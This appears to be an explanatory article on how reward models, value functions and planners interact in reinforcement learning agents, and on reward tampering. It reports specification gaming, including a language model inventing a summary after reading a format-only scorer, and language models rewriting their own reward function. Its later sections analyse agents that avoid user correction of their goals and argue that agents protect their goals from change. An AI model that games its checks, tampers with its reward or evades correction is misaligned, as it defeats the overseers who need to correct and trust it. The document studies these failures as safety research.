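# Separating value estimates from reward evaluation in AI agents, and what it does for safety

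## The parts of a learning agent: reward, reward model, value function and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as possible. The program is the agent, the world it acts on is the environment, and the score is the reward. Researchers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. Such an agent usually has more than one evaluator inside or around it. One scores what has just happened, while another may predict that score or estimate how much of it is still to come. A designer can keep these evaluators separate or merge them, and the choice matters for safety because it affects what the agent does once the score changes or stops measuring what the designer wanted.

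### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. The policy is the part of the agent that maps states to actions. It may be a lookup table, a neural network or a search procedure.

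The reward function is the rule or program that scores each state or step. In a working system it is software connected to other components, though textbook mathematics takes it as given. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward process that consists of the implemented reward function, a mechanism that collects sensor data for it, and sometimes a channel through which users can update it. They distinguish the observed reward, which is the number this process delivers to the agent, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, earning a point for every diamond in a goal area and losing one for every rock there.

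What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The return at each step is that step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step, or Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Most of the learning rules below come from this identity.

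### Values, and the errors that train them

A value function estimates the return in advance. It comes in two forms:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows its policy. V is the expected return from a state, and Q is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because of where it leads, as with a chess position one move from checkmate.

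The environment supplies rewards, but the agent has to work out values for itself. It could play to the end many times and average the totals. That method is noisy, and it is no use for a task that never ends. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the estimate after every step instead:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The TD error, δ, is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better-informed one based on the reward that just arrived and the value estimate for the next state, V(s′). If the new estimate is higher, V(s) rises, and the learning rate η sets how far it moves. This is called bootstrapping because the correction relies partly on another estimate, V(s′). A bootstrapped return extends the idea over several steps by adding up the real rewards from those steps and using a value estimate in place of everything after them.

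A reward model is also a learned predictor, but it predicts the reward for a single step rather than over the long run. Its training error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that this is the TD error with γ set to 0.

The term "reward model" also has a second use. Where no program can score the task, developers train a model on human judgements of whole episodes or answers, then use its output as the reward. That output is the observed reward itself, not a forecast of a score that comes from somewhere else, so any mistake in it becomes part of what the agent learns to pursue.

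### Agents with different parts

Murphy sorts reinforcement learning methods partly by what the agent learns. In Q-learning, the agent learns only Q, and its policy is implicit in the rule of taking the action with the highest Q in each state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, but their updates are noisy, so learning can be slow. Adding a learned value function as a baseline reduces this noise and produces an actor-critic agent, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor selects actions and the critic evaluates them and sends back the TD error. A positive error means that an action turned out better than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

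These agents are all model-free. They store long-run evaluations, or tendencies to act, with no record of what leads to what. A model-based agent learns which state follows each action and what reward comes with it, then computes values from these one-step facts. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, a study of how people and animals choose, describes the trade-off between the two approaches. Planning takes time and computation, but a planner can immediately work out how a change in one place affects choices elsewhere. Model-free learning allows fast choices with little computation, but it discards information about the specific outcomes of actions.

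The online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses a kind of agent that cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and only observes its output for situations that actually occur. When such an agent imagines a future while planning, it has to score that future with its own reward model, usually with help from a value function.

### A chain of three states

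For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B and then to C. It receives a reward of 10 on leaving C, which ends the episode, and no reward for the earlier steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of C is 10, the value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent can also end the episode directly from A for a reward of 5. Since 8.1 is greater than 5, a trained agent goes through B and C instead.

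Now suppose the reward at the end of the chain drops to 0, and a planner and a TD learner each discover this by being placed in C once and leaving it. The planner's reward model now predicts 0 for that step. The next time the planner is in A, it adds up the rewards along the chain, gets 0, and takes the side door. The same experience lowers only the TD learner's value for C. Its value for A is still 8.1, so it heads down the chain.

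The values come down only as the agent keeps walking. With a learning rate of 0.5, and counting the visit to C as the end of the first walk, they change like this:

| After walk | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

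A's value falls below the 5 on offer at the side door only after the fifth walk. A faster learning rate shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Even with η = 1, where each update overwrites the old estimate, the value of A stays at 8.1 until the third walk. Longer bootstrapped returns update A's value sooner, but the agent still has to travel from A to the end at least once. Russek and colleagues therefore call the difference between the two kinds of agent categorical, rather than a difference in learning speed. The planner needs no further experience of the path if its reward model already reflects the change. If the reward model hasn't been updated, the planner also walks to C.

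The Dyna architecture is a middle case. A Dyna agent keeps cached values like a TD learner, but between real steps it also runs extra TD updates on remembered or simulated transitions. With enough of these updates, the value of A can fall before the agent takes another step. Experimenters run the same kind of test on animals by spoiling a food and watching whether the animal still works for it.

### Three senses of "separate"

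The planner in this example did well because it could correct its reward prediction separately from its long-run values. But evaluators can be separate in several ways, and separation in one way does not guarantee separation in another.

In the plainest sense, the reward model, value function and policy are separate if they are different variables or networks in the code. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* relies on this sense, because an engineer can locate a large value function in memory even if nobody can interpret its contents. The engineer can then freeze or replace one part and leave the rest alone. Q-learning does not separate value from policy in this way, so any change to Q could change the agent's behaviour.

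With separate training signals, a reward model learns from rewards as they arrive, while a value function learns from the TD error, which includes the value function's own estimate of the next state. In a lookup table, a wrong reward prediction stays in its own entry, but a wrong value can spread backwards to every state that leads to the one with the error.

The parts can also be separated by when they are used, since some operate whenever the agent chooses and others only during training. A planner consults its reward model at each decision. A critic helps train the actor, which can run without it once training stops. Dyna uses its learned model between decisions to change cached values that the agent reads later.

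In an actor-critic agent, the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) are separate in some respects and merged in others. They are separate in the code, since each has its own parameters, though designers may let them share some network layers. They are merged in the training signal, since the same TD error can train both. They are also separate in when they are used. Correcting a mistake in the critic after training doesn't change what the agent does, because the mistake has already shaped the actor.

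Keeping a reward model separate in the code, even in its own network, does not ensure that it represents reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Perhaps she likes vegetables, or perhaps she dislikes them and eats them for her health. Common methods of learning rewards from choices do not distinguish these cases, and tend to assign high reward to whatever people expect to bring later benefits. This error, called reward-value conflation, produces a reward model that is closer to a value function.

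### Gaming, tampering and drives

These distinctions matter because of two kinds of failure, one in how agents get their reward and the other in what they keep pursuing.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned it by flipping the block upside down.

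Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing the reward process. Everitt and colleagues divide it into tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, and tampering with the information the function receives. They give the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set the score directly. Seizing the reward signal like this is called wireheading. The term recalls 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The rats pressed it so persistently that they neglected food and sleep.

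Writers disagree on how the two terms relate. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering. Separating the two is more helpful here because they have different remedies. The Lego reward function worked exactly as written, so its designers needed to write a better one. But a better reward function gives little protection against an agent that can rewrite it.

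Language models provide an example of each. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a list of tasks in which one file, meant to contain an article to summarise, was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary. This is gaming because the model did not change the script. All the models they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often.

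In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks sometimes tampered with their own reward function by rewriting it, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that summarises the experiment, adds that the training sequence was artificial and may not arise naturally. The result is therefore better evidence that gaming can grow into tampering than that it usually will.

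Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that a human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. They count this as gaming, but it also looks a lot like tampering, because the hand interfered with what the human could see, and the human's judgement was the training data for the reward.

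The other family of failures starts from instrumental goals. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about when it can do so and doing so increases its observed reward. Clearing a rock out of the way to reach a diamond is a harmless example. It becomes a problem if the agent keeps clearing rocks when there are no diamonds left to fetch. Drive-like behaviour is this persistent pursuit of something that once led to reward, even when it no longer serves the outcome the reward was meant to score. The TD learner that keeps walking to C for no reward shows a mild, temporary form of it. If learning had stopped before the reward changed, the agent would have kept walking there indefinitely.

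Any proposal to keep reward evaluation and value estimates apart raises the questions of whether it makes the agent less likely to tamper with its reward and whether it makes the agent less likely to pursue means as if they were ends. These two goals may conflict. Everitt and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning agents will often have an instrumental goal to tamper, because tampering can raise the observed reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues, in effect, that an agent that plans with learned values is generally not trying to maximise the reward signal. Such an agent pursues whatever its values mark as desirable, and the reward only changes those values, so a robot with a reward button might or might not come to want the button. If that is right, a gap between value and reward could weaken the incentive to tamper, but it also lets an agent keep wanting things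 that are no longer worth anything.

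## How an agent plans with a learned reward model and a value function

A planning agent can use both its reward model and its value function in the same decision. The weight of each depends on how far ahead the agent looks, so two agents with the same reward model and value function can still choose differently.

### One planning step

Planning also requires a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent proposes a sequence of actions and uses the world model to predict the state after each one. Researchers call the result a rollout, or an imagined trajectory. The reward model scores each step of the rollout, and the value function scores the last state because the rollout has to stop somewhere. The agent adds up these scores, repeats the process for other action sequences, and picks the sequence with the highest total. Usually it carries out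 only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again.

The total is the bootstrapped return. For a rollout of n steps it is

Ĝₜ = r̂ₜ + γr̂ₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(ŝₜ₊ₙ)

Each r̂ is the reward model's prediction for one step, and V(ŝₜ₊ₙ) is the value function's estimate for the last imagined state.

Take the chain from A through B to C again, with a side door at A that pays 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the reward for leaving C drops from 10 to 4. The reward model has already learned this, but the value function still gives 9 for B and 10 for C. The agent's score for walking down the chain now depends on where the rollout stops:

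| Steps imagined | From the reward model | From the value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |

If the agent imagines only one or two steps, it relies on an out-of-date value and heads down the chain. If it imagines three, the rollout includes the step whose reward has changed, so the agent takes the side door. The longer rollout is better here only because the reward model is right. If the reward were still 10 and the reward model wrongly predicted 4, the shorter rollouts would lead to the better choice.

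### Why the agent needs both predictors

An agent could plan without a reward model or a value function if it could imagine a task through to the end, run the true reward code on each imagined state, and add up the rewards. Most agents can't do this, because the task is too long or because the reward depends on something no code can compute in advance, such as whether a person will be pleased.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why an agent needs a reward model even though its value function already includes future reward. Suppose the value falls suddenly along a rollout, as it does from 10 at C to 0 once the episode ends. The agent may have just collected the reward it expected, or the value function may be inconsistent. The TD error distinguishes the two cases. If the reward model predicts 10 for that step, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and the predictions are consistent.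 If it predicts 4, the error is −6, so at least one of the predictors is wrong.

The agent can find such a mismatch without acting, and can change one predictor to fit the other. But it can't learn which one is right by imagining outcomes. It needs real rewards for that, because they are its only evidence of whether either predictor matches the world.

### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has separate outputs for reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it without giving it the games' rules (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. The hidden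 state doesn't have to resemble the board or screen, as long as it supports these predictions.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows actions that have high estimated returns, high probability under the policy output, or few visits. When it reaches a new state, MuZero computes the bootstrapped return for the path and averages it into its estimates for the actions along that path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the actions visited most often.

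For training, the program replays a recorded stretch of a game. It feeds the real actions through the dynamics network for five steps and compares each output with a different target:

- The reward output should match the reward the game actually gave.
- The value output should match the final result in board games. In Atari, it should match ten real rewards plus the search's own value estimate for the state after them.
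- The policy output should match the proportion of visits that the search gave to each action.

In Atari, only the reward target comes entirely from the game, while the policy and value targets depend partly on MuZero's own estimates. The separation is also incomplete, because one combined loss trains all three outputs and the networks they share. Changing how the value output learns can therefore alter the reward predictions. In board games, where the score is decided only at the end, Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward loss and rely on the value function for all evaluation.

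### Dreamer and later world-model agents

The Dreamer agents have similar parts but use them at a different time. In the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the world model starts from recorded states and imagines 16 steps ahead. A reward predictor scores the steps and a critic estimates the value of each state. The agent combines these into a λ-return, a weighted average of bootstrapped returns of different lengths:

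Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ((1 − λ)Vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Raising λ from near 0 to near 1 shifts weight from the critic's early estimates to predicted rewards. Training then adjusts the actor so that high-return actions become more likely. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Correcting the reward predictor after training could therefore change MuZero's next move, but not Dreamer's.

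The actor learns only from imagined trajectories, but the critic also learns from recorded real rewards, which get a lower weight. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps this arrangement and changes how the world model learns its representations.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, relies even more on imagination. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and never let it play the game while learning. They fitted the world model to the recordings, then added a reward head and a policy that imitated the human players. They then froze the world model and used it to simulate play, improving the policy with the reward head and a new value head. Obtaining diamonds takes human players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the finished agent did it in 0.7% of hour-long games. It crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of games,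 compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on the language model Gemma 3.

An agent trained this way never discovers during training that an imagined reward doesn't exist in the real game. The researchers reduced this risk in two ways. Half of their training data was successful sequences, and they kept these out of the world model's training at this stage to avoid "optimistic generations". They also penalised the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players.

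Some agents from 2026 deal with the problem at other stages. A reward model trained only on observed states may score imagined ones inaccurately. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) therefore uses the world model to predict the states that follow a series of recorded actions, without further observations, and trains the reward head to predict the real rewards from those imagined states. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive games. The agent's world model and reward model are both programs, and its planner searches for a sequence of actions that the reward program scores above zero. If the game then does something the world model didn't predict, the agent abandons the plan and uses the mismatch to repair the world model.

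### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

The reward model is learned in all these agents, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed keeping the basic evaluator fixed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines an architecture that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. A hard-wired intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in constraint. A trainable critic predicts future values of that cost. An actor then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated total cost and outputs the first action in it. LeCun (2022) says in his slides that the trainable part is equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning and that it implements subgoals.

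LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent behavioural collapse or "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", a reason quoted in the critical essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Training can't corrupt a component that doesn't learn, and the agent can apply it directly to imagined states without a learned copy.

The intrinsic cost is fixed, but the slides define it as a function of the state, which comes from learned perception and world models, so errors in those models still affect it. If the perception module keeps learning, the same formula may also start responding to different things in the world. The critic can also be wrong, which matters most when rollouts are short. The design remains a proposal, and Meta AI listed how to train the critic among its open questions.

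### Search finds the errors

Every evaluator in these systems makes mistakes, and search makes some of them worse. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all really worth 5, and its score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 8.2, although the chosen plan is still worth only 5. Choosing the highest score favors plans that the agent overestimates. This is harmless when all the plans are equally good, but not when the largest overestimates are for strange, bad plans missing from the training data.

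Bakshi and Bose (2026, *Goodhart in the Planner*) measured the effect by giving the same planner either the true reward or a learned copy. The planner started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each step it generated 256 noisy variations on the policy's plan, each 20 steps long, and executed a weighted average of them. A temperature setting controlled how heavily the average weighted the best-scoring plans. The reward model was learned from comparisons of pairs of video clips or movement sequences. The main experiments used the real simulator instead of a world model, so mistakes in predicting movement could not explain the results.

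| Task and labels | Imitated policy alone | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping robot, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

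The figures are true returns. Hard search with the learned reward was worse than the imitated policy on all four tasks. The drawer result is the most striking, because that reward model agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, while hard search never did. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air in front of the handle.

Testing on held-back labels didn't reveal the problem because the test plans differed from the ones the planner considered. A different drawer model, with 500 synthetic labels, was right on 88% of held-back pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true returns on the planner's candidate plans. The hopping robot's model did badly on the recorded data but much better on the planner's proposals. For the human-labelled drawer, the problem seems to come from 55 pairs of clips that the labeller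 couldn't tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they put only the other 245 pairs in true order, it still never opened the drawer.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far the planner's estimate of its own improvement can be off:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s

Here σₑ is how much the reward model's error varies across the candidate plans, and s measures how far the search concentrates on a few of them. If the planner weights all the plans equally, s is 0. If it puts all the weight on the best of 256 plans, s is about 16. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm because it doesn't change their ranking. But if the error can vary as much as the scores, no amount of search can guarantee an improvement.

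The most effective remedy was to label the planner's own trajectories. Using half of the 500 available labels this way raised the drawer result under hard search from 504 to 834. Another method estimated the reward model's reliability from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals and limited the search to match. It was the safest method in the tests, but partly because it searched so little, and with the human-labelled drawer model it switched search off. Harder search against the learned reward helped on a window-opening task, where it raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. All the tasks were simulated and the networks were small, so the effects may differ in size in larger systems, though developers of language models see the same pattern when they optimise against learned reward models.

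### Errors in the world model

A planner can also exploit errors in its predictions of what its actions will do. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation, in which a policy finds transitions that the world model predicts incorrectly and gets high imagined returns that don't transfer to reality. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which each round of planning lowered the true return while the predicted return stayed high.

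Even a perfect reward function doesn't prevent this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, over all possible policies, a world model must put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its ranking exactly matches the true ranking or, trivially, every policy scores the same. The result still holds for near-optimal policies alone.

Some of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon:

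H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, and ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. Planning is safe in this sense if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count, is no more than H. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H only to 101. MuZero on Atari and Dreamer both use γ = 0.997, which corresponds to 333 steps and would require δ to be about 0.00001. A learned model of a complex game is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. However, the formula describes the worst case, and both agents play well without this guarantee.

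*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how reliable MuZero's predictions are. The researchers trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the total reward each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real total. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps. They grew with the length of the sequence, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, and were larger for actions that the policy was unlikely to take. On the two control tasks, models from early in training were inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. More search can't lead an agent to a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

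He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts, so that the search depended on the learned model alone. The search failed completely on two of the three tasks. With the policy's guidance restored, it stayed closer to familiar actions, and prediction errors were smaller on the task where the researchers measured them. So MuZero's policy output both speeds up the search and keeps it away from plans that the model would evaluate inaccurately, much as Dreamer 4's penalty keeps its policy near human play.

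### How far ahead to imagine

Rollout length determines which evaluator's mistakes matter most. Suppose an agent expects the same reward at every step and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997. With a 16-step rollout like Dreamer's, the reward model supplies about 5% of the discounted return and the critic supplies the rest. The rollout would have to run for about 230 steps for the reward model to supply half.

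Short rollouts limit the errors that build up in the world model. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans inside a learned model, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task. It suggests that short rollouts and replanning at every step keep these differences small. But an agent that uses short rollouts needs a value function to account for rewards after the rollout ends. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, adding a learned value function made performance less sensitive to rollout length. The planner that Bakshi and Bose tested had no value function, which is probably why the hopping robot did worse under hard search even with the true reward. In most of those runs the robot fell over before the episode ended, and a 20-step plan can't account for a fall on step 30.

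With a short rollout, the agent depends on learned value estimates, which may be out of date. A longer rollout lets it respond faster to a change in the reward model, but only if the world model stays accurate over the whole rollout.

### The true reward code or a learned copy

The experiments by Bakshi and Bose suggest that a planner should use the true reward code whenever it can. The true reward kept its advantage when they replaced the simulator with a learned model of movement. Hard search with the true reward reached 688 on the running task and 1,013 on the drawer task, well above the imitated policy. With the learned reward, going from gentle to hard search lowered the results from 377 to 255 on the running task and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task.

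Learned evaluators can sometimes work as well as exact ones. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the real rules of Go in its search, including the actual result whenever an imagined game finished. MuZero used its own value estimate even for finished games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still matched search with a perfect model, even with 10 seconds of thinking time per move after training with about 0.1 seconds. MuZero trains on an enormous number of games produced by its own search, so its evaluators learn from the kinds of positions that the search reaches. Training on such positions also helped most in the drawer experiment. In Atari, by contrast, the benefit of extra search levelled off at about 100 simulations, which the researchers thought might reflect a less accurate model.

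An agent can't always plan with the true reward code. MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning, so a reward program written for real game states couldn't be applied to them. Using the true code also removes only the errors in a learned copy, not flaws in the reward function itself. In the Lego task, a planner with perfect access to the reward function would still flip the block, and might find the trick sooner. Access does let the agent choose which reward function to apply to an imagined future. It can use its current one even if its plan would change that function later, an approach called current-reward optimisation.

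## Judging the future by the present reward function

If an agent can access the computer that runs its reward function, it can raise its reward by changing the world or by changing the reward function itself. Designers could isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences, so they look for ways to remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

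They write Sₜ for the state at time t and Θₜ for the settings of the reward function at that time, so the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). When a standard agent chooses an action at time k, it tries to maximise the sum of the rewards it will observe up to the last step, m:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Current-reward optimisation scores the same future states with the settings at the moment of choice:

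R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Suppose one plan keeps a diamond in the goal area for ten steps and earns 1 point per step. Another plan leaves the goal area empty and rewrites the reward function to give 100 points per step. The first sum gives these plans 10 and 1,000 points, while the second gives them 10 and 0, because the present reward function gives no points for an empty goal area. The agent may still predict that the rewrite would work, but the rewrite no longer adds to the plan's score. The agent can't change Θₖ either, because those settings are already in place when it chooses.

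### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives an agent can have. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information is available to the agent when it decides.

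Effects only travel along the arrows, so influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal, a means to more reward, only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. When the reward function can change, the first action, A₁, can affect the next reward, R₂, along two paths:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

On the first path, the agent earns reward by changing the world, for example by pushing a diamond into the goal area. On the second, it tampers with the reward function. This leads to Claim 1, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The word "may" is there because an arrow only shows that an effect is possible. For instance, the agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives every state the highest reward.

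A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. *Agent incentives* gives a test of this kind that is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision, such as the choice of a whole policy. The test never misses an incentive, and whenever it flags one, at least one problem with the same diagram has it.

### Rocks and diamonds

To show tampering in practice, Everitt and colleagues add a user and two reward tiles to their rocks-and-diamonds grid. One tile sets the reward for each rock in the goal area, and the other sets the reward for each diamond. Each time the agent steps on a reward tile, that reward switches between −1 and +1. The user wants diamonds, but the game starts with a reward of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both rewards.

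A standard agent does best by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

An agent that uses current-reward optimisation has no reason to do this, but its goal can still change partway through the game. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

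A considering agent takes future changes to its goal into account when it plans. It predicts that if it crosses the user's tile, it will start gathering diamonds, which count as −1 under its present reward function. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks.

An ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function. It also sets out to gather rocks. The user is directly below its starting square and there is a wall to the right, so the direct route crosses the user's tile. The agent has no reason to avoid that route. After the user corrects the reward function, the agent plans again with the new one and gathers diamonds.

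| Agent | Reward per rock at the end | Reward per diamond at the end | What it gathers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |
| Considering | +1 | −1 | Rocks | 1 | −1 |
| Ignoring | −1 | +1 | Diamonds | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show the reward per step when one of each gathered object is in the goal area. Only the ignoring agent does what the user wants, and that depends on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks too, because it has no reason to seek correction.

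The considering agent never touches the special tiles, but Everitt and colleagues still count its detour as tampering because it prevents the correction to the reward function that the user expected to happen when the agent passed by. So current-reward optimisation removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function, but not necessarily the incentive to stop someone else from fixing it.

### The goal-preservation argument

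The considering agent's behaviour fits a general argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function does. If an agent's goal changes, it will then act to serve the new goal, usually at the expense of the present one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to burn them. Burning books is harmful by the agent's original goal, so the agent had good reason to guard that goal.

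The same reasoning applies when the original goal is wrong. Correcting the goal and sabotaging it can rate equally badly under the present reward function, because both lead the agent to pursue something else. An agent that plans for its own future therefore has a reason to resist both. Omohundro also warns that a capable system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

This argument assumes that the agent takes future changes to its goal into account, which an ignoring agent doesn't do. Everitt and colleagues took the idea of an ignoring agent from Orseau and Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. An ignoring agent is also simpler to build, because it only has to compare plans using its present reward function, act, and then plan again. A considering agent has to predict how its reward function might change and work backwards from the last step to determine what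 it would do under each version.

The disadvantage is that an ignoring agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. It would walk over one of the special tiles if that tile were on its shortest route. It may also start work that it later has to undo. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

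### Two claims and three assumptions

Claim 2 says that a considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. The path behind this incentive is

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where the present settings, Θ₁, determine R₃. By controlling Θ₂, the agent controls what it will do next. Claim 3 says that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all. It plans A₂ as if Θ₁ would still apply, so no path to a reward goes through Θ₂.

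Claim 2 depends on three assumptions. The first is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function. An agent might then change it to convince them it will cooperate. Omohundro describes a more hostile version, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even at its own expense, and shows this to others to deter them.

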